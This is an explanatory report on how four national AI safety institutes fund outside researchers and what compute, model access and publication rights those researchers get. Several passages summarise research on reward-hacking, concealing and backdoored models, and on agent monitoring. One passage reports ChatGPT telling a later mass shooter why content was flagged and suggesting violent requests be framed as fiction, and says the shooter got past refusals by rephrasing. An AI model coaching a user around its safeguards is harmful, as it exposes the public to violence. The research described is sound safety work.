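# How the Canadian, Japanese, Singaporean and Korean AI Safety Institutes Fund and Work with Outside Researchers

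## The four institutes and what outside researchers need

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Less than a year later, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies. They describe the early institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such an institute can ask a company for a model, test it and advise ministers, but it cannot license the model or forbid its release. Most of the work centers on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

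Canada, Japan, Singapore and Korea all gained an AI safety institute in 2024. All four rely on universities and public research bodies for much of their science, so their work depends a good deal on the terms they offer outside researchers. Outside researchers are people who work for neither the institute nor the company whose model is being studied.

### How the four began

Japan opened the first of the four institutes on February 14, 2024, within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). According to METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the institute's provisional tasks were to examine standards and methods for safety evaluation and to work with the British and American institutes. Nine ministries and other central government bodies took part at the start, along with four public agencies and research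 institutes. By August 2025, a chart from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) showed twelve ministries and five organizations around a small secretariat. Araujo and colleagues noted that the institute had ruled out doing its own research and development, so the partner organizations are the natural place for it.

Singapore gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, announced the center in *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), and it opened at Nanyang Technological University that November. The center reports S$50 million in funding from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. It originally worked on "trust technologies", a broader field than AI safety. It became the country's AI safety institute on May 22, 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's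 *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Its funding and first grant plans therefore predate its safety mandate.

The Canadian institute followed on November 12, 2024, as part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal innovation department. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists an initial budget of C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research organization based in Canada, would fund investigator-led research, in which scientists propose the questions, and the National Research Council, the government's research body, would carry out government-directed projects.

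Korea's institute opened fifteen days later. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had promised it at the AI Seoul Summit in May, and Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* identified the host as the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI's headquarters are in Daejeon, but the institute is in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. Its first head, the information security professor Kim Myuhng-joo, said at the opening that it would support Korean AI companies "rather than working as a regulatory body", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page directs job applicants to ETRI's recruitment site.

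The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, are both abbreviated as CAISI. Confusing them matters most when the subject is model access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and "US CAISI" several versions of the classifiers that guard their models, plus details such as documented vulnerabilities. Without the "US", a reader could think the Canadian institute had received this privileged access. The OECD's policy database avoids the ambiguity by using "CAISI Canada" in its entry *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), though "Canadian institute" and "US center" are even clearer.

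### Money, compute, model access and permission to publish

A researcher who wants to study the safety of an AI model may need all four of these. Different parties control them, so a researcher who gets one seldom gets the others with it.

A ministry can fund salaries, students and bills without asking any AI company. But the versions of a model that interest safety researchers most, such as an unreleased version or one without its trained refusals, are generally not for sale.

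Compute is the processing power needed to run or train models, and it comes as machine time or cloud credits. It lets a researcher run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, but not a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. A large model's weights are also of little use to a laboratory without the machines to run them.

Model access is the permission and technical means to run or inspect a model, and for closed models the developer decides whether to grant it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to sending queries and reading the answers. Araujo and colleagues think the institutes' government status probably helped them negotiate for more, since companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily risk stricter rules later. But the researchers an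 institute funds don't share that leverage. A professor with an institute's grant has no agreement with the company unless somebody arranges one, and a company that trusts a government's testers may not trust a university laboratory as much.

Even government institutes can be denied access to new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a September 2026 Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation. In June, OpenAI had restricted the limited release of a new model to the United States, while Anthropic had cut off all access to some of its models because it could not reliably enforce a restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model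 to US only* (2026). OpenAI's freeze was short, with a public release announced for July 9, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). During those weeks, however, a researcher in Toronto or Seoul could have had full funding but no access to the model.

Permission to publish is the easiest of the four needs to overlook because it usually comes with an ordinary academic grant, but it often doesn't come with deeper access to a model. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the safeguards that companies can ask for, along with temporary accounts that expire automatically and document rooms on company premises. They favor such safeguards because they make companies more willing to grant access. But a non-disclosure agreement that lets an academic see more of a model can also limit what they can publish about it.

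### Levels of model access

Researchers often sort access into three technical levels. In the definitions Charnock and colleagues use, black-box access means sending queries and observing outputs. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its internal activations and the gradients used in training. For someone applying to a public program, a more practical order is the public interface, free credits, special access, model weights, and finally a company's internal documents.

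**The public interface** is what any customer can use, through a chat window or a programming interface. It is enough for studying whether a model answers the same question differently in Korean, Japanese and English, a problem that Korea agreed to investigate with Japan and Singapore in 2024. A few hundred or a few thousand queries would cover much of that study, but they would be too few to find very rare failures.

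Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, so *p* = 0.000001. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). A test of 1,000 queries will miss the problem 99.9% of the time. A researcher needs about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. One failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and an estimate with a standard error of about 10% takes around 100 failures, or about 100 million queries. If each query cost a tenth of a US cent, 3 million queries would cost $3,000 and 100 million would cost $100,000.

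**Free credits** cover that cost. They make the one-in-a-million study possible, though still laborious, provided that the company also lifts its limits on how fast a customer may send queries. Credits also help close a large gap between testing and deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

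Jones and colleagues also found a way to forecast risk in a large deployment from a small test. For each query, they measure the probability that it draws out the bad behavior, even when that probability is low. The highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises, so they fit a curve to the ten highest values in the small test and extend it to the larger deployment. When they forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

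That saving depends partly on access, however. Most of their experiments read the probabilities directly from the model, which takes one pass through the network. An outsider whose interface hides those probabilities has to sample the same query repeatedly, which the paper calls "naively expensive". Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they wrote their test queries with a special version of Claude that customers do not get. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), who work at a university, save queries differently in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method uses the model's internal representations to find half-finished answers that look likely to end in failure, and keeps shifting more of the samples toward them. Researchers with access to a model's internals therefore need fewer queries, and credits alone do not provide that access.

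Credits also leave the model's safeguards in place. Even with a million free queries, a researcher cannot tell from a refusal whether the model has a dangerous ability.

**Special access** goes beyond what any customer can buy, and this is the kind that can settle that question. Charnock and colleagues list several forms of it:

- versions of the model from before its release or from partway through training
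- "helpful-only" versions, which never had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests
- the option to switch off the filters on inputs and outputs

An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model can measure how much it would help someone planning a cyberattack. Companies have reasons for caution, since a leaked or misused version could help a real attacker, and the probabilities that some interfaces return can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues still judge gray-box access, which includes substantial information about the model, to be "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They worked from public information, so their account may overstate or understate the access companies actually give.

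Time is often the tighter limit. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the British institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Special access has so far not allowed a full examination of a closed model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model.

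With access to a model's **weights**, a researcher can look for internal signs that the model is deliberately underperforming on a test, or retrain it to bring out behavior that ordinary questions miss. In practice, this means working on open-weight models, which researchers can study without a company approving each project. But an open model's weights can't show how a closed model behaves behind its own filters, and a finding about one may not carry over to the other.

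**Internal documents** are a separate kind of access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "outside-the-box". The category covers training data, source code, logs and organizational records. It also includes helpful-only models, which Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access, so the labels are not yet standard. Documents let an outsider check whether a company's published safety results match its private ones. In one case, the nonprofit evaluator METR had to rely instead on OpenAI's attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Reading documents may not reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. Charnock and colleagues consider some backdoors very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator with the full training data and the model's specification.

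They generally think that the different kinds of access "do not appear to be substitutable", though they accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. So if a public program supplies plenty of one kind, such as cloud credits, that is no evidence that it supplies any other.

### Questions for each country

There are six questions to answer about each country's arrangement. Who pays? Who chooses the projects, the scientists who propose them or a ministry with its own list? Who may apply, and does that include researchers abroad or in companies? Does the award include anything besides money, such as compute or credits? If the institute has access to company models, does the researcher get it too? Who may publish the results, and who reviews them first?

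Public records usually answer the first few questions well, because governments like to announce grants. The wording on model access needs more careful reading. When Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership in October 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) promised regular exchanges on evaluation methods, but spoke only of "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This plan between two governments is not evidence that a joint evaluation has taken place, and it doesn't mention access for university researchers.

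## Canada: research grants through CIFAR

CIFAR receives C$27 million for investigator-led research out of the Canadian institute's initial five-year budget of C$50 million. The money moves through a contribution agreement, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the AI minister. Under this kind of conditional transfer, the department provides the money, and CIFAR runs the competitions and has to account for what it spends. The remaining C$23 million covers everything else, including government-directed projects at the National Research Council and the institute's office in the department.

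CIFAR already managed federal money for AI research under the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which began in 2017. Through it, CIFAR appoints leading researchers as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and supports work at three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR's share of the strategy's second phase is C$208 million over ten years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). The safety program is about an eighth of that size, and many of its grants have gone to Canada CIFAR AI Chairs.

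### How CIFAR chooses projects

The safety program's directors are Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and member of Mila, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. They lead a research council that advises CIFAR and helps judge proposals. In late 2024, CIFAR sought council members from any discipline or sector. The role involved monthly video meetings and came with a small honorarium. The nine members who joined the two directors came from the three national institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

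The rules of a competition are set out in CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), the call for the second round of its small "Catalyst" grants. Applications opened on October 3, 2025, and closed six weeks later. One or two principal investigators could apply, and each needed a faculty post at a Canadian university. The lead applicant had to be a social scientist or humanities scholar, because this round was for "sociotechnical" questions about AI's effects on people and institutions. Applicants wrote up to seven pages on their aims, methods and milestones and attached a detailed budget. The research council and external experts then scored the proposals with these weights:

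- potential impact on society, 35%
- originality and significance, 25%
- the applicants' research excellence, 15%
- feasibility, 15%
- the mix of disciplines on the team, 10%

Impact on society thus counted more than twice as much as the applicants' standing. This weighting helps newcomers with practical ideas but may hurt theoretical projects whose uses are years away.

Under the faculty rule, independent researchers and company staff can join a project but not lead one. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes one winning team that includes people from Cornell University, the nonprofit FAR.AI, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. A researcher in Singapore or Seoul could take part in the same way, but a Canadian professor would have to hold the grant.

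CIFAR describes the program as independent, and its council and outside experts score the applications, but the government still has some influence. Applicants had to explain how their project served the Canadian institute's priority research areas, and the National Research Council has a seat on the council that reviews applications. The priority requirement probably excludes few projects, since the areas range from synthetic content to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. CIFAR also welcomed topics it had not listed.

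The three national institutes have people on the council, and their researchers are on 18 of the 24 teams that won awards up to March 2026, judging by the affiliations in CIFAR's announcements. That includes all ten teams in the first Catalyst round. The institutes bring together much of Canada's AI talent, so a high share would be likely under any fair process, and it fell to three teams out of eight once CIFAR asked for social scientists. But the call contains no rule for council members whose colleagues apply, and the external experts are the only visible safeguard against conflicts of interest.

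Winners have to report to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing. They also present their findings to the council and at an annual meeting. The call doesn't require government review of papers before publication, and the directors said in a February 2025 webinar that the program's work would generally be public and open source. Permission to publish should therefore not be a problem for researchers who study public or open-weight models.

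### Four rounds of awards

CIFAR announced 24 awards between June 2025 and March 2026.

| Awards | Announced | Number | Amount for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst grants | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | C$1 million |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | C$1.4 million |
| Alignment grants | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second | C$660,000 for the first year |
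| Sociotechnical Catalyst projects | March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | Over C$1 million |

The first Catalyst grants were meant for quick, exploratory work. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* that CIFAR planned to fund up to six projects. It ended up choosing ten. According to Brooks (2025) in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, each project would also support up to two postdoctoral researchers. If their salaries come out of the C$100,000, two would use up most of it. The sociotechnical round also grew, from a planned six projects to eight. CIFAR's announcements don't give the number of applications, so it's hard to tell how competitive either round was.

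**Solution Networks** are teams of up to six people who build a tool or practice that others can use. Each safety network gets C$700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). The International Development Research Centre, a federal body that funds research in developing countries, co-funds one of them. Under CIFAR's general terms for such networks, a full team receives up to C$280,000 a year, of which C$220,000 is for the members and C$60,000 is for direct costs. The safety networks get C$350,000 a year, so their terms must differ somewhat, but much of their money may also go to members' time.

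**The alignment grants** came through the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute leads. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the Canadian institute was contributing up to C$1 million through CIFAR for Canadian research, and directed applicants to the British institute's website. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) repeats the C$1 million figure in its headline, but four grants of C$165,000 come to C$660,000, or C$1.32 million if all four receive a second year. The headline may repeat the maximum originally offered.

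The eight sociotechnical projects could receive up to C$140,000 each, or C$1.12 million in total. The actual total was over C$1 million, so the average award was more than C$125,000, close to the maximum.

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts the program's 2025 grant spending at C$2.4 million, which is exactly the total for the first twelve projects. Adding C$1 million for alignment and slightly more than that for the sociotechnical projects brings the total awarded by March 2026 to about C$4.4 million, or 16% of CIFAR's C$27 million. The share would be about 15% if only the first year of the alignment grants were counted, and 18% if every grant ran to its maximum.

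By then, about 28% of the institute's first five years had passed. If CIFAR's C$27 million covers the same period, a smaller share of it had gone to grants than even spending would imply. CIFAR hasn't necessarily been slow, because some of the money presumably pays for administration, meetings and work at the national institutes. Its announcements give no breakdown.

The national institutes have been building up their own safety work. In 2025, Amii set up a five-person team made up of two applied research scientists, a machine learning engineer, a postdoctoral fellow and program leadership (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026, *Amii Trust & Safety*). It plans to study weaknesses in frontier models and ways to design and test new safeguards. Mila has an "AI Safety Studio" that works on the risks of companion chatbots, and Vector assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Davidson lists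 both among the highlights of CIFAR's 2025 review.

More grants should follow. A call for up to three new Solution Networks closed to expressions of interest on April 21, 2026, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026). It had two streams, one on the risks of synthetic content and one on AI safety in the Global South. Each team needed at least one member from Amii, Mila or Vector. People from government and industry could join, but without a stipend. CIFAR excluded purely technical projects and those that mainly aimed to advance a field of study. In mid-2026, CIFAR's page on the networks still listed only the first two in safety. If three more networks received C$700,000 each, total awards would rise to about C$6.5 million, or 24% of the budget.

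### What the researchers study

Bei Jiang, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the University of Alberta, has one of the four alignment grants. Jiang wants to measure the rate of failures so rare that ordinary testing never finds them, such as an unusual prompt getting past a model's safeguards. Without a reliable estimate of that rate, a regulator can't set a limit on it, and a developer can't tell whether a new version is safer than the last. Jiang plans to use statistical tools that other fields developed for rare events and that few people have applied to language models.

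Importance sampling is a standard tool for this, though neither CIFAR nor Amii (2026) names the tools. The tester draws queries from a distribution *q*, in which failures are common, instead of the real distribution *p*, and weights each failure by *p*/*q* to correct for the distortion. Suppose a model fails once in a million real queries but once in a hundred test queries, because the queries that cause failures are 10,000 times more common in the test. A run of 10,000 test queries would then produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimated failure rate would be (100 × 1/10,000) ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. Reaching the same precision with ordinary queries would take about 100 million of them.

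The weights are hard to find. A tester who changes the mix of questions has to know how often real users ask each kind. Companies have that information in their logs, but outsiders usually lack it. A tester who instead steers the model's answers needs gray-box access. Even with good weights, a test that leaves out a whole type of failure will give too low an estimate, and the result won't reveal the mistake. Jiang's grant pays for work on the statistics, but how well the methods apply to closed models will depend partly on what the companies disclose.

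Linglong Kong, also at the University of Alberta, is studying what to do when a deployed model misbehaves, for example because it has learned to collect rewards without doing the intended task or to hide what it is doing. Kong will test whether further training on a small number of examples can correct such behavior reliably enough to serve as a safety mechanism. If it can't, developers will need more fundamental safeguards. The experiment requires a model that Kong can retrain, so open-weight models are the obvious choice.

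In the first Catalyst round, Gauthier Gidel of Mila proposed an automated way to find weaknesses in language models. He plans to borrow optimization methods from attacks on image systems, which search for small changes to a picture that make the system misread it. These methods often use a model's gradients, which show how a change in the input would affect the output. The need for gradients again favors open-weight models, since a company's public interface doesn't return them.

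Other projects need much less access. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto are studying whether a chatbot becomes more politically persuasive as people get used to it. Earlier research found that one conversation can change beliefs. Sevi and Mekik will survey a nationally representative sample of voters in several waves and compare people who talk to the chatbot repeatedly with people who talk to it once. They will also test whether personalizing the chatbot from earlier conversations makes it more persuasive. This should let them separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of personalization. An ordinary commercial model could be enough, although the results would be easier to interpret if the model did not change between waves.

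One Solution Network is building a tool to help courts deal with AI-generated material. Its directors are Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman, who works at the University of Waterloo, Osgoode Hall Law School and Vector. They are concerned about forged images and videos, and court documents in which a language model has invented material. Hiring an expert to check evidence is often too expensive, so the team plans a free, open-source tool that both court staff and people without lawyers could use.

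Grossman wants the tool to identify when its results are uncertain, and thinks that ruling out even 50% to 70% of synthetic content would be a big step. Its usefulness will also depend on how often it flags genuine videos. If 50 of 1,000 videos were fake, a tool that caught 70% of forgeries but also flagged 10% of genuine videos would flag 35 forgeries and 95 genuine videos, so most of the videos it flagged would be genuine. A court could still save time by using such a tool to decide which videos to examine more closely, but a judge couldn't treat its result as proof.

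The other Solution Network works on Nigerian Pidgin English, which over 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify Pidgin as toxic or offensive, so moderation systems may censor ordinary speech. The team will build the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin and release them with an open-source toolkit for auditing and correcting models. A network of citizens in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and the models. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University direct the project. Three of its six members work at Nigerian universities, so researchers based outside Canada can be full members of a CIFAR team, at least in this type of award.

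### Compute and model access

The 2025 Catalyst call offered money, help finding collaborators and support in recruiting postdocs, but no machine time, cloud credits or access to any company's models. Applicants who needed computing power had to explain how they would get it, and could spend no more than 20% of the project's costs on it, or C$14,000 a year for a project with the full C$70,000 a year.

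The C$14,000 cap on compute is enough to find a one-in-a-million failure but too little to estimate its rate well by ordinary sampling. It is worth roughly US$10,000, which would buy 10 million queries at a tenth of a US cent each, assuming that CIFAR counts query fees as compute. A tester should expect about ten failures in that many queries, which gives an estimate with a relative standard error of around 32%. The cap will hardly matter for a survey experiment or a study of Indigenous governance.

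CIFAR's announcements of the first Catalyst grants and the Solution Networks don't mention compute or model access. The alignment grants do include "specialized compute resources and expert support", which the British-led fund arranged for its projects. None of the four award announcements offers special access to models, and CIFAR's summary of its 2025 review doesn't mention any. A funded professor would have to arrange that access separately with a company.

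Academic compute in Canada was already scarce when the program began. The federal evaluation describes a C$40 million project to give AI researchers more dedicated computing capacity, with priority for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Several of the project's main steps ran one to two years late, mostly because procurement was slow and many parties were involved. In 2024 the government committed another C$2 billion to AI compute. Papernot said this was "really just keeping us afloat", meaning that academics would have just enough to do their research. Because chairs get priority, a computer scientist who holds one may get compute more easily than a sociologist with the same grant.

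In July 2026 Anthropic committed C$10 million directly to Canadian research, including credits for its Claude models at several universities, as BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* reported. The reported partners include Amii, Mila, Vector and the University of Toronto, so some CIFAR grant holders may benefit, but the list doesn't include CIFAR or the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Credits alone wouldn't give researchers special access. The money is for "beneficial and responsible applications of AI", which is broader than safety research, and BetaKit could not immediately establish how Anthropic would divide it.

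Papernot has suggested research that could reduce what outsiders need. He argued that the right cryptographic methods could let the developer, instead of the regulator and the public, bear the cost of testing and monitoring whether a system has a particular property. This would suit a country whose researchers have little compute. However, it would help only with properties defined precisely enough to check, and developers would have to adopt the methods voluntarily or be required to by law.

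### Known risks before existential ones

At the February 2025 webinar, Régis and Papernot said the program would begin with known and emerging risks, including deepfakes, misinformation, bias and threats to privacy. It would not initially focus on the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. They excluded research on AI's environmental impact to make the best use of the program's resources and keep it focused on safety.

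In Lowey's account, the point about resources explains only the environmental exclusion. The directors' wider argument was that adoption depends on safety. Régis said that people will not adopt AI unless they think it is safe, and Papernot called safety a prerequisite. If adoption is the goal, it makes sense to start with harms that people already encounter. Small grants also suit research on these harms, because C$100,000 can pay for a year's work on a deepfake detector or a privacy method, and the team can measure whether it works.

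The argument against this order is that research on how people might lose control of advanced AI could take many years, so a program that waits for clear evidence of the danger may start too late. In its description of the program, written before it named the directors, CIFAR promised work on both short- and long-term risks.

CIFAR soon began funding research on longer-term risks. The ten grants of June 2025 included a project by Yoshua Bengio of Mila to develop a guardrail that monitors AI agents. Another, by Gillian Hadfield of Vector, uses debate between AI agents to test and improve their reasoning about social norms. The alignment grants, which followed eight months later, deal directly with deceptive models and unsupervised groups of AI agents. In January 2026 CIFAR listed the loss of human control among the problems the program was meant to address. Near-term projects still received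 more money, mainly because of the two Solution Networks.

### New money in 2026

The federal government promised the institute another C$50 million in its AI strategy of June 4, 2026. The money is for tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research and conducting transparent evaluations of AI models, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The strategy specifies no share for CIFAR or universities. "Technical research" could equally mean more grants, more work at the National Research Council or more staff in the institute itself. If CIFAR received 54%, as it did from the original budget, it would gain another C$27 million.

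Another part of the strategy makes a firmer commitment to researchers outside government. It includes funding for roughly 70 more appointments under the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). The program covers AI research in general, so how much of this funding goes to safety will depend on whom CIFAR appoints. The strategy also includes C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, more than twice the new money for the institute.

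In September 2026 the government invested C$150 million in LawZero, a Montreal AI safety non-profit that is trying to build a new kind of model, and Germany is adding €100 million, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026). Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* describes the Canadian money as an investment in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI. Bengio's Catalyst grant, fifteen months earlier, was for C$100,000. The C$150 million is more than five times CIFAR's entire safety budget and about 34 times what CIFAR had awarded by March 2026.

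LawZero plans to build models, which costs far more than a typical professor's project, so the two sums aren't a fair measure of how much the government values each kind of work. CIFAR's grants support 24 teams with very different ideas, while LawZero's money backs one approach. But a Canadian researcher who wants to develop a safer model at large scale will probably get the resources sooner at LawZero than through a CIFAR grant.

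## Canada: government-run research and access to company models

In the Canadian institute's government-run research stream, the government chooses the questions and the National Research Council leads the work, whereas CIFAR grants fund professors to study questions they propose at their universities. The institute is also the natural federal body for AI companies to deal with on safety testing, so a Canadian researcher who wants special access to a model might look there first.

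### The National Research Council's projects

The institute's office in the innovation department oversees the research agenda. The National Research Council runs the government-directed projects under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate that is usually not legally binding.

By late 2025 the institute had begun 13 of these projects, according to a briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada that is dated September but mentions events from November. Their topics include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. CIFAR had made 12 awards by then. The note doesn't list budgets for the 13 projects, so it is unclear whether the two streams received similar funding.

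At the launch, the Government of Canada intended this stream for its own priorities, such as cybersecurity, and for projects with other countries' safety institutes. A government needs some research that few professors would propose. For example, the Canadian institute contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to an international multilingual testing exercise. Running a shared test in these languages is useful to a country where people speak them, but a proposal to do so might not do well in a CIFAR competition that gives 25% of the score to originality and significance.

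CIFAR publishes calls with deadlines and scoring rules, but it is less obvious how outside researchers can join this stream. The briefing note mentions "domestic and international partners" in the government-directed projects but doesn't explain how the National Research Council picks them, or whether a university partner may publish without the government's approval.

### The memorandum with Cohere

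The institute's mandate included model testing from the beginning, but when it opened, a senior official told The Logic that Ottawa was still deciding which risks to check for and whether to seek access to systems before release. The institute has no regulatory powers, so it needs a company's consent to test a closed model.

The innovation department's briefing note cites a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, as an example of the institute's partnerships on "AI safety research and testing". But the memorandum that the government announced on August 19, 2025, is for exploring how to use AI across the public service and building up Canada's ability to use and export the technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, and the minister responsible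 for procurement signed the memorandum.

The announcement mentions the safety institute only in a background list of government measures on AI. It doesn't mention safety tests, special versions of Cohere's models or university researchers. If the briefing note refers to this memorandum, it makes the agreement sound more relevant to safety research than the announcement does. The note gives no date, so it could also refer to a separate agreement between Cohere and the institute, but it doesn't describe any terms.

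The August memorandum could also put the institute in an awkward position, because its minister has agreed to help a company find customers and its scientists might have to report that the company's model is unsafe.

### The review of OpenAI

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June because of messages about violence, but had not told the police. In a letter to Solomon later in February, OpenAI wrote that it discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. It promised to get better at catching people who evade its safeguards and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

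Solomon spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on March 4 and said he would ask the safety institute to examine the company's work. News reports differ on what exactly it would examine:

- OpenAI's "model", in a Canadian Press story that the radio station CKOM carried
- a report from OpenAI on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators, in BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*
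- OpenAI's new safety protocols, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*

Access to OpenAI's safety procedures is different from access to its models. The procedures determine which conversations the automated systems flag, which of those the staff read, and which the company reports to the police. Testing ChatGPT, even without its safeguards, would not explain why nobody called the police about the first account. Solomon said the technology had flagged the case and human assessors chose not to escalate it. To examine that decision, the institute would need OpenAI's internal documents and records.

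Written procedures alone would not be enough to judge whether a threshold is sensible. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A rule that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would give reviewers 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. A higher threshold might catch only half of the planners but wrongly flag just 0.001% of the others, leaving 50 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Someone assessing the threshold couldn't work out these error rates from the written rule and would need data on the conversations the system flagged and on some it missed.

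Those data are private conversations, which is a good reason not to share them freely. Michael Geist, a professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot activity to the police could harm privacy.

The institute seems to have had less access than Solomon first indicated. On April 10, he said it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). Twenty days later, he said the institute was still settling "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI" (Narcity, 2026, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). He indicated that the negotiations included sensitive information about algorithms, and described them as "probably a little beyond negotiating the info".

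The second statement is the better guide because it is later and more specific. Neither statement mentions model weights, unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards. Solomon publicly claimed access only to OpenAI's safety procedures, and he then qualified that claim.

The institute does not appear to have published its report. Its web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, lists a blog post from July 8, 2026, on what information AI evaluators should share, but nothing on OpenAI. The minister may have received the findings privately, because he originally asked for technical advice to his office. In April, however, he promised that "we will get accountability", and said the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate. Without a published report, people outside government can't tell what the institute saw or whether it was enough.

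In September, the American magazine Mother Jones published the first account of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Its journalist Mark Follman reviewed large parts of the chat history, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Follman found that ChatGPT had explained why OpenAI flagged the earlier content and had suggested presenting violent material as fiction or a hypothetical. ChatGPT refused some requests, but the shooter got around the refusals by repeating or slightly changing the requests.

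An outside researcher could use an ordinary account to test whether today's ChatGPT still gives in like this. OpenAI also declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, which researchers can't find out by testing the public interface. A coroner's inquest in British Columbia will consider the role of AI in the shootings and might reveal some of the missing information.

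### Mythos and the cyber security centre

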